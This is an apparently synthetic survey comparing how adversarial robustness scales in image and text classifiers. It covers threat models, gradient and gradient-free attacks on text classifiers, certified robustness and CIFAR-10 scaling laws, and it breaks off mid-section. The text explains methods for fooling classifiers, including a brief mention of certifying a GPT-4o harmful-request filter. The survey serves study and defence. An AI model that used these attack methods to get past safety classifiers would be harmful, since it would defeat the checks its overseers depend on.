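# Adversarial robustness and model scale in images and in text

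## What adversarial robustness and scale mean for images and text

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately changes its input to make it err. The changed input is called an adversarial example, as long as the correct answer stays the same. For example, someone might slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of a horse so that a classifier labels it a truck, though people still see a horse, or add ten stray words to the end of a spam email so that a filter lets it through. Researchers have known about this weakness in neural networks since 2013. Many other weaknesses have shrunk as models grew, so it is natural to ask whether this one does too.

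The effect of scale on adversarial robustness seems to depend on the kind of input. Robustness improves slowly and predictably with scale among image classifiers that have had adversarial training, meaning that their developers trained them on attacked images with the correct labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fitted curves to models of many sizes and concluded that robustness "slowly grows then plateaus". *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found a "noisy and task-dependent" trend among language models without adversarial training, with larger models sometimes resisting attack better than smaller ones and sometimes not.

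The two studies did not measure the same thing, so the difference between their results may not be due to images versus text. Only the image models had a defence. The image study varied model size, data and training compute together, while the uneven text trend is for model size alone. The image attack changes every pixel slightly, whereas the text attack adds ten or more whole tokens (units of text, such as words or parts of words, from the fixed vocabulary a language model reads).

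The defence probably accounts for some of the gap. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), model size alone has a weak effect, and scaling trends are clearer with adversarial training. That is a summary of the literature that relies on Howe and colleagues, so it is not a second measurement. For images, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a smooth trend across many kinds of model, with attack success falling by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that figure averages over random perturbations, geometric masks and standard sets of corrupted or redrawn images, which are much weaker than an attack that searches for the model's weak points. Part of the apparent difference between images and text may therefore come from differences in study design.

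### Early history

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

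A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a quick attack called the fast gradient sign method. It shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the model's error. They attributed neural networks' vulnerability to their near-linear behaviour, which lets many small changes add up to a large one. The method also made it practical to train on attacked images, which on MNIST cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

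Researchers working on text could not simply copy this. Belinkov and Glass (2018) explain in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and no way to take a gradient with respect to discrete input symbols.

### What an attacker may change

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A threat model states the attacker's rules, and the core of it is a set $A(x)$ of inputs that the attacker may submit in place of $x$. The worst of these is

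$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

If the model errs on $x^{*}$, then $x^{*}$ is an adversarial example. Nothing in the formula ensures that $y$ is still the right label for $x^{*}$, so the choice of $A(x)$ must ensure it.

For an image, $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel, and the usual set is

$$A_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

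The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255, especially on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. Each of the 3,072 numbers in such an image can then move up or down by at most about 3% of the full range.

For a text $s$ of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, two sets are common. In one, the attacker may replace up to $k$ tokens with any others:

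$$A_k(s) = \{s' \in V^n : s'_i \ne s_i \text{ for at most } k \text{ positions}\}$$

In the other, the attacker leaves $s$ unchanged and appends $N$ tokens. Howe and colleagues use this second set, with $N$ equal to 10 or 25 depending on the attack.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the standard measures of distance between images. They include the $L_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any one number, and the $L_0$ distance, which is the number of pixels that differ. The usual image budget is an $L_\infty$ limit, so every pixel may change slightly. A budget of $k$ replaced tokens is an $L_0$ limit, so only a few positions may change, but each may change completely. A fairer comparison with text would let the image attacker change a few pixels to any colour, but the main image results do not come from attacks of that kind.

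The scores also differ. Image researchers mostly report clean accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the same share under a specified attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the most robust model reaches 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Howe and colleagues instead report the attack success rate, the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong afterwards. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, so the most robust model in *VanillaBench* has an attack success rate of just under 20%.

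The choice of score can make larger models look more robust, though, even if they resist attacks no better. In the Pythia family of language models, clean accuracy on a film-review task rises from 86.1% in the smallest model to 95.5% in the largest. If attacks succeeded half the time against both, robust accuracy would still rise from 43% to 48%.

### Gradients, embeddings and access

An attacker who wants to maximise the loss can use the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. With an image, the attacker can follow the gradient directly, as the fast gradient sign method does.

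A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and then computes with those vectors. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings. But an attacker can normally submit only tokens, so they can use the gradient as a hint about which token to try next.

A white-box attack uses access to the model's parameters, which is needed to compute a gradient. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or a different model that the attacker controls. White-box attacks can be much more effective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.3% clean accuracy. A seven-step white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy and then applied to the original, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. When the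 copy had received only ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%. Someone who ran only this last test would have concluded that the classifier had almost no weakness.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

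The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst allowed version of each training input. Training then adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss on those worst versions, which is the outer minimum. If this average were close to zero, no attack inside $A(x)$ would fool the model.

In practice, nobody solves the inner problem exactly. For images, the common approach is to take about ten gradient steps on every training image. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each round of updates then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Howe and colleagues use a coarser version for text. In each round, they attack the current model on 200 examples, add the results to a pool, and train on 1,000 examples that mix the pool with clean data.

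Attacks search imperfectly for the worst-case input, so every robustness score is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Text is especially prone to this problem because the search is harder. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that robustness "can seem misleadingly strong under weaker budgets", so they ran their token-swapping attacks for up to 512 steps. If attacks on text fall further short of the worst case than attacks on images do, some of the measured robustness of language models comes only from attacks failing to find the right tokens.

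### Scale and transfer

"Scale" covers four quantities that can vary separately. Parameters are the numbers inside the model. Data is the number of training examples or tokens. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, roughly six operations per parameter per token for an ordinary language model. Inference compute is the arithmetic used to respond to one input, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text a model generates before its final answer.

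It matters which of the four a study varies. Bartoldson and colleagues beat an earlier record for robust accuracy by about one percentage point, using the same training compute and a model a third of the size. They did this by dividing the compute differently between parameters and data. In the text experiments, larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but more training compute. Scale therefore helps there when examples are scarce, but not when compute is.

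Input size (the number of pixels in an image or tokens in a prompt) is a separate variable from these four. Bartoldson and colleagues' models range from 6 million to 316 million parameters, but all of them classify the same 32×32 images. A longer prompt or a higher-resolution image may well give an attacker more to change.

"Transfer" also has several meanings. It can refer to whether robustness carries over as a model grows, for example whether the ten-billion-parameter successor to a robust billion-parameter model withstands the same kind of attack, run afresh against it. In attack transfer, a single input altered to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in 2013, even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, and it makes many black-box attacks possible. The two can be related, since Mądry and colleagues found that higher-capacity networks were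 also less vulnerable to inputs borrowed from other networks. But a model can resist every borrowed input and still fail badly against an attack that uses its own gradients. Howe and colleagues use "robustness transfer" to mean that a defence trained against one attack also holds against a different one.

### Pixels are discrete too

Ordinary digital images are, strictly speaking, discrete like text, because they store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value at most 17 settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. A ten-token suffix from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ possible versions. Both sets are finite, but too large to list.

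The image problem is easier because pixel values form a fine, ordered grid. A value of 118 is almost the same colour as 117, so the loss changes little from one to the next, and the gradient at one point is a good guide to the points nearby. Carlini and Wagner therefore ignore the whole-number requirement, solve the continuous problem and round at the end. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, compared with a budget of eight steps. When rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired the image by changing one pixel value at a time, and the repair never failed. The fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 barely needs rounding, because it moves each value by exactly eight steps.

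The shortcut has limits. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports almost no difference between rounded and unrounded attacks when the changes are large. But very small changes often stop just past the boundary between two classes, and rounding can push the image back across it. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) notes more generally that a real system receives a slightly different image from the one the attacker optimised.

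Rounding pixel values gives real protection only when very few levels remain. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), an ordinary MNIST classifier had 0% robust accuracy with 256 levels and about 75% with two. Reducing MNIST digits to two levels loses little because they are already nearly black and white. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested colour photographs with a form of rounding that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. With 20 levels per colour, a gradient attack that was not adapted to the rounding still cut accuracy from 94.89% to 7.86%. With three levels, accuracy fell only from 91.74% to 87.81%. At 20 levels, neighbouring levels are about 13 steps apart on the original scale, yet the attack succeeded without moving any value by more than three. This is probably because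 passing on the errors preserves local averages, and the perturbation survives in them.

Tokens have no such order. Their numbers in the vocabulary are labels, so token 4,018 may be unrelated to token 4,017. An attacker can move an embedding along its gradient and then look for the nearest real token, as in some of the early attacks that Belinkov and Glass survey. But that token may be far away and mean something else.

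## How attackers search over pixels and over words

Pixels and tokens differ most in how easily an attacker can search through them. An image of two pixels and a film review of three words illustrate the difference and are small enough to work through by hand.

### Two pixels

Suppose an image has only two grey pixels, with values 100 and 150 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A classifier turns them into a score and labels the image "horse" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. If an attacker changes the two pixels by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the score is

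$$s = 6 - 0.6\,\delta_1 + 0.2\,\delta_2 - 0.1\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The last term makes the effect of each pixel depend on the other, as in real networks. The attacker may change each pixel's value by at most 8 and wants to push the score below zero. Lowering the score raises the loss.

The standard attack on image classifiers, projected gradient descent, repeats three operations. It computes the gradient, moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and brings any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues write one round as

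$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{A_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. With a step of 4, the toy attack runs as follows:

| Round | Slopes of the score | Pixels after the step | Pixels after projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100, 150 | 6.0 |
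| 1 | −0.6, +0.2 | 104, 146 | 104, 146 | 4.4 |
| 2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 108, 150 | 108, 150 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.6, −0.6 | 112, 154 | 108, 154 | −1.2 |
| 4 | −1.0, −0.6 | 112, 158 | 108, 158 | −3.6 |

The label flips in round 3. The second pixel's value first fell and then rose, because its slope changed sign once the first pixel had moved. The fast gradient sign method, which makes the full allowed change in one step, would have moved the pixels to 108 and 142, where the score is 6.0, the same as at the start.

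That single step fails because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood. If the slopes at the start held everywhere, a step of 8 would bring the score to −0.4. That estimate is off by 6.4, compared with 1.6 for a step of 4 and 0.1 for a step of 1. The error grows with the square of the distance, so an image attacker can reduce it by taking many smaller steps.

An attack that takes small steps can still get stuck. If it starts from pixel values of 93 and 143, which are also within the budget, it lowers both and stops at 92 and 142 with a score of 2.8. The model still labels the image "horse" there, and every small change gives the attacker a worse score. Attackers usually deal with this by restarting from several random points.

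The starting point seems to matter much less in real image classifiers than in this toy example. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses for each image were close together with no outliers, even though the attacks ended at points far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments do not rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

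The attack also takes little compute. Each round needs one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the slopes for all pixels at once. Ten rounds therefore take ten of each, whether the image has two pixels or a million.

### Three words

Now take the review "a good film", which a classifier labels positive. The attacker may replace "good" with "fine", "solid", "decent" or "terrific", and for this example people would still call the review positive after any of these swaps. Each word has an embedding of two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, measured from the position of "good", which therefore sits at (0, 0). The review is positive when this score is above zero:

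$$s = 1 + 2v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1^2 + v_2^2)$$

At "good" the score is 1 and the slopes are 2 and 0, so the attacker should lower $v_1$. Lowering it by 0.8 reaches the point (−0.8, 0), where the score is −0.28 and the label flips. But no word has that embedding. The nearest word is "good", 0.8 away, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the attack.

The attacker can instead use the gradient to estimate the score of each available word. The estimate for a word $w$ is the current score plus the gradient multiplied by the change from "good" to $w$.

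| Word | Embedding | Squared distance from "good" | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.25 |
| solid | (−1, −2) | 5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| decent | (−1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | −2.0 | −0.75 |
| terrific | (−2, 3) | 13 | −3.0 | 3.5 |

The word with the best estimate, "terrific", makes the review look more positive. The second best, "decent", flips the label. An attacker would have found "decent" by running the classifier on the top two words, but not by relying on the estimates alone.

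The error here is half the squared distance, and something similar holds for any smooth classifier. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, write the approximation as

$$C(v') = C(v) + \langle \nabla C(v),\, v' - v \rangle + O(\|v' - v\|^2)$$

where $C$ is the classifier's output, $v$ is the embedding of the original text and $v'$ that of the changed one. They point out that even synonyms can lie far apart, and that common network components have kinks where the slope changes abruptly. They blame this for the poor success of attacks that choose words by gradient alone. A pixel attacker faces the same error term but can shrink the step. There is no word halfway between "good" and "terrific".

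### Shortlisting swaps with the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, built an attack on such estimates for classifiers that read text one character at a time. The classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. If $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for character $b$ at position $i$, the estimated rise in loss from replacing $a$ with $b$ is

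$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this number for every possible replacement at every position. HotFlip then keeps the ten most promising altered texts, runs the classifier on them, computes new gradients and repeats. Making 20 changes to a 200-character news item with an alphabet of 70 symbols takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Running the classifier on every possible replacement instead would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

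On AG News, a dataset of short news items in four categories, the attack could change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Sometimes one character was enough. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier move a report about the South African township of Soweto from world news to science and technology.

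The word-level attack did much worse. It could swap a word only for one with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and it could not change common function words. It fooled a film-review classifier on 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had got right. Because so few swaps were allowed, this is weak evidence that the classifier would resist a less restricted attacker. Ebrahimi and colleagues also suggest that character-level classifiers are more fragile because they compute an embedding for any string, including misspellings, which fills the embedding space more densely than a fixed list of words does. If so, character-level classifiers are a little closer to image classifiers in this respect.

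Lei and colleagues rely less on the gradient. Their attack is a form of greedy coordinate search, which changes a text a little at a time and always takes the best change found so far. The attack uses the gradient to find the positions where the classifier is most sensitive, then tests the allowed replacements at those positions on the classifier itself. Because the gradient is used only to choose positions, a bad estimate of the effect of a large change does less harm.

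Greedy search can miss word swaps that work only in combination. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also proved that greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value if each swap helps less when others are already in place. But they proved that this property holds only for two simplified kinds of network, which do not include modern language models.

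Their attack often needed only small changes to the text. Paraphrasing one sentence about prices changed a classifier's rating of a dog owner's long, delighted review of a grooming salon from 100% positive to 100% negative. A few rewordings, such as "build" for "construct", changed the rating of a mailing-list message about programming from 100% legitimate to 100% spam.

### Mixing words and rounding back

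Another way round the problem is to let the search pass through mixtures of words and return to real words at the end. Instead of choosing one token for position $i$, the attacker gives every token $j$ in the vocabulary a probability $\pi_{ij}$ and feeds the classifier the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j} \pi_{ij}\, e(j)$$

These probabilities vary continuously, so ordinary gradient steps work again. But a mixture of words can flip the label even when none of those words does so alone. In the toy review, half "fine" and half "solid" gives the point (−0.75, −0.25), which scores −0.19 and flips the label. "Fine" alone scores 1.25 and "solid" alone scores 1.5, so neither flips it.

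Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, reduced this gap by adding randomness during the search. They optimise a table of numbers $\Theta$ with one entry for each position and token, and draw the mixtures from

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T)}{\sum_{v} \exp((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T)}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is random noise and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the search mostly sees mixtures that resemble real text. Extra terms in the loss penalise unnatural wording and drift from the original meaning. At the end, the attacker draws complete texts from the final probabilities and submits them until one fools the classifier.

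This attack cut the accuracy of BERT, an early transformer language model that researchers often use as a classifier, from 94.2% to 2.5% on AG News. BERT-Attack, the strongest earlier method, had cut it to 10.6%. BERT-Attack restricts which words may replace which, while Guo and colleagues only penalise bad replacements. Despite this difference, some texts probably survived the older attack because its search was poor. Guo and colleagues note that image attacks, by contrast, had long been able to reduce the accuracy of undefended models to zero.

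The attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker rounds mixtures back to real words. In *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, Gaiński and Bałazy (2023) optimised mixtures in the same general way and compared two kinds of rounding. Rounding all positions at once left BERT with 43.7% accuracy on AG News. Accuracy fell to 2.7% when they rounded one position at a time and re-optimised the rest after each step to compensate. They started with the most evenly spread mixture because rounding it weakens the attack most, and early on many other positions can still adjust.

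### Searching without gradients

Some attacks need no gradient. In the toy review, an attacker could run the classifier on all four alternatives and find "decent". Trying every combination is impractical for longer texts, since 20 words with four alternatives each give $5^{20}$ versions, or about $10^{14}$. A greedy attacker instead tries the 80 single swaps, keeps the best and repeats.

TextFooler chooses replacement words from lists of words with similar meanings. BERT-Attack and BAE instead use a language model to generate replacements that fit the context. Gaiński and Bałazy compared these methods with the gradient attacks on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. Before the attacks, BERT correctly classified 99.6% of the AG News texts and 98.2% of the IMDB film reviews.

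| Search method | AG News: accuracy left | AG News: queries per text | IMDB: accuracy left | IMDB: queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym lists (TextFooler) | 16.2% | 334 | 0.6% | 761 |
| Model-proposed words (BERT-Attack) | 20.1% | 620 | 0.6% | 900 |
| Model-proposed words (BAE) | 12.6% | 424 | 0.2% | 651 |
| Mixtures, rounded all at once | 43.7% | 102 | 30.5% | 100 |
| Mixtures, then random sampling | 12.9% | 1,098 | 6.3% | 1,082 |
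| Mixtures, rounded one by one | 2.7% | 496 | 0.3% | 1,647 |

The effective text attacks needed hundreds of queries or more, compared with about ten rounds for a typical image attack, though the comparison is rough because gradient attacks also require backward passes. The ranking changes with the task. Rounding one by one was clearly best on AG News, but the gradient-free methods did just as well on IMDB. The sampling attack of Guo and colleagues left 12.9% here, against 2.5% in their own test on the same dataset with a different copy of BERT and different texts. Text has no counterpart yet to projected gradient descent, which researchers can run on almost any image classifier and expect to come close to the best that gradients allow.

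### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can fail either because none exists within the budget or because the search missed one. In the two-pixel case, someone relying on the run that stopped at a score of 2.8 would have recorded the image as robust, even though another allowed image scores −3.6.

The same thing happens with real classifiers. In one of Gaiński and Bałazy's tasks, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the attacker can change only the first sentence. TextFooler found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at 94.7%. On the same model and task, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 3.9%, and rounding one by one reduced it to 2.4%.

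An attack success rate is therefore only a lower bound on vulnerability. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change alters the label, gives a bound from the other side:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If larger text classifiers survive more attacks, they may have fewer adversarial examples, or the examples may just be harder to find. This complicates any claim about how scale affects robustness.

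Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measured all three quantities for small character-level classifiers. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. On AG News, their best classifier had 74.8% clean accuracy, which a strong attack limited to one such edit reduced to 62.20%. They then tested every possible one-edit version of each text, up to 85,686 per text, and found a true robust accuracy of 62.07%. The attack's result was within 0.13 percentage points of the true value, so text attacks can be nearly perfect, at least on small classifiers with a budget of one character.

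With two edits, the number of versions runs into the billions, too many to check. The attack left 46.47% accuracy and the certificate covered 13.93% of the texts, so the true accuracy lies between those figures. With one edit, the certificate covered 38.80% of the texts, while the true accuracy was 62.07%, so much of the two-edit gap may also come from a loose certificate.

### Certificates for text

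The certificate that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the usual definition assumes inputs made of real numbers and so does not apply directly to text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore measure changes to the text by Levenshtein distance, where the unit is one edit. They bound the effect of one edit on each layer, multiply the bounds, and train the classifier so that the product is at most 1. If the correct label then leads the runner-up by 2.7 points, two edits cannot change the prediction.

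This takes a single forward pass, but the constraint greatly lowers accuracy. On sentences from film reviews, the same type of network reached 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with the constraint. The method also does not cover transformers, the networks behind modern language models, because their Lipschitz constant has no upper limit and a one-character edit can change how the text splits into tokens.

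For large models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which they took over from work on images. They run the classifier on many randomly damaged copies of the input and let the copies vote. Suppose each copy of a 40-word text keeps only four random words and hides the rest. If an attacker changes $d$ words, the vote of a copy can change only if it kept at least one of them. With $n$ words in the text and $s$ kept, this happens with probability

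$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

For three changed words $\Delta$ is 27.7%, and for four it is 35.5%. With two labels, a winner with 80% of the votes keeps its majority after any three changes, but perhaps not after four. The guarantee holds against any attack, including future ones. In practice it is statistical, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample. It also covers only the voting system as a whole, not the underlying model.

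*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words instead of hiding them, so that the certificate also covers insertions and deletions. It applies this to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 5,000 forward passes per certificate. In the main comparison, the best methods certified on average about one word on Yelp business reviews, 2.9 on IMDB film reviews and 12.4 on SpamAssassin emails. Length alone cannot explain the difference between the IMDB reviews and the emails, because both average around 230 words. Probably a few surviving words are enough to recognise spam, while a film review depends more on particular words.

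A higher deletion rate gives larger certificates but a less accurate classifier. When Huang and colleagues raised the minimum deletion rate on IMDB from 50% to 95%, the average certificate grew from 0.34 to 4.26 words, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.3%.

Results for larger language models are of a similar size. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports average certificates of 1.58 words for film-review sentences and 3.51 for AG News with GPT-3.5, using 1,000 altered copies of each text. These figures have three weaknesses. First, the method shortens each text to its most informative words and certifies only the shortened version. Second, the bound multiplies $\Delta$ by a stability factor between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 enlarges the certificate, so it needs its own justification. Third, the proof assumes that two texts look identical once their differing words are hidden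 and filled in again, which may not be true when the filler is a synonym of the hidden word.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified the robustness of a GPT-4o classifier that flags harmful requests. When tokens were replaced at random, the certificate covered 2.02 changed tokens on average.

Certificates of one to four words cover far fewer changes than the main experiments on scale in text allow, where Howe and colleagues let the attacker append 10 or 25 tokens. The SpamAssassin certificates reach ten words on average, but only for a voting system that uses a small part of each email. Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each certified a single base model, so their results cannot show whether certificates grow with model size. The evidence on scale so far comes from attacks, and a failed attack does not prove that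 no successful one exists.

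## Image classifiers: the CIFAR-10 scaling laws and ImageNet results

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to about 71% in six years. Both figures are for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Many of the best classifiers were very large and came from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. It was unclear how much of the progress came from scale and how much more scale could add. Two groups tried to find out by training hundreds of classifiers and fitting curves to the results.

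### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 adversarial training runs with eight WideResNets, networks that slide small filters across an image. The networks had 6 to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the team made more with image generators that turn random noise into pictures step by step. Each network trained on 5 to 100 million generated images and, with rare exceptions, saw each one only once, so the runs measure the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

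They also varied the quality of the images, mainly by cutting the number of steps the generator took. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, where 0 would mean no measurable difference. The FIDs of their seven sets ranged from 1.65, the best, to 35.54.

They then attacked each classifier on the real test images with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. This attack gives robust accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does but takes much less compute. They recorded robust accuracy and a loss, which is the error on clean images plus five times a penalty for how far an attack shifts the classifier's output.

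### The fitted law

The curve has the same form as a well-known scaling law for language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term of the loss shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain if $N$ and $D$ were unlimited. The fitted values are $A = 6.69$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $B = 9.89$, $\beta = 0.23$ and $E = 0.48$.

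Image quality changes two of these constants. For images with an FID of $F$, the law uses

$$E_F = E\,(1+F)^{0.16}, \qquad B_F = B\,(1+F)^{-0.28}$$

Worse images raise the floor, and they also shrink the part of the loss that further images of the same kind can remove. A straight line fitted to the trained classifiers then converts loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

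Working through the formula for a few cases gives the following predictions:

| Parameters | Training images | FID | Network term | Data term | Floor | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.731 | 71% |
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 0.695 | 74% |
| 3.66 billion | 5 billion | 1.65 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 0.639 | 78% |
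| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 76% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 90% |

The second row describes a classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues actually trained. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and 93.68% clean accuracy. The formula predicts accuracy under the slightly weaker attack, and allowing for that, the classifier did about a point better than predicted. That may be because one in eight of its training images was real. The formula also predicted the loss well on two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it, but it did badly on the worst set.

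The third row uses 100 times as much compute as the second and gains about four points. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the best use of extra compute is to increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate. This holds only for good images. For the worst image set, a simpler fit implied that most of the extra compute should go into a larger network, because adding more bad images helped so little. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

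### How firm is the plateau?

The predicted plateau of 90% assumes perfect generated images. With the best images available in the experiments, the same formula levels off at about 84%. Both figures are well above any observed accuracy. They are extrapolations that assume the loss has the fitted floor and that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy continues down to that floor.

The floor greatly affects predictions for larger runs. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor, and a more complicated formula, which has one. For $10^{25}$ operations, about 7,000 times the compute of their record run, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, while the two formulas with a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63. This corresponds to a robust accuracy of 88% for the power law and roughly 80% for the other two. All three formulas fit the existing runs well, so the runs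 alone don't show whether the curve flattens. The best independent support for a ceiling is a small human study, in which people gave the original label to only about 90% of the attacked images.

By their estimate, matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with perfect training images. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Under the fitted law, the best way to use this compute is to train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images. Even then, the predicted accuracy is about 89%, one point below the plateau.

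The number is so large partly because each parameter takes a lot of compute to train. These runs needed about 7,800 operations per parameter per image, compared with about six per parameter per token for an ordinary language model. The attacks during training account for a factor of nine, and most of the rest comes from applying each filter at many positions in the image. An image classifier and a language model with the same number of parameters can therefore differ enormously in compute, so it is risky to plot them on one axis.

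### Compute without new data

Debenedetti and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about compute. They trained 320 WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, the strength of the training attack, the length of training and whether to add one million generated images. They then divided the range of training compute $C$ into 19 bins, took the most robust classifier in each and fitted

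$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

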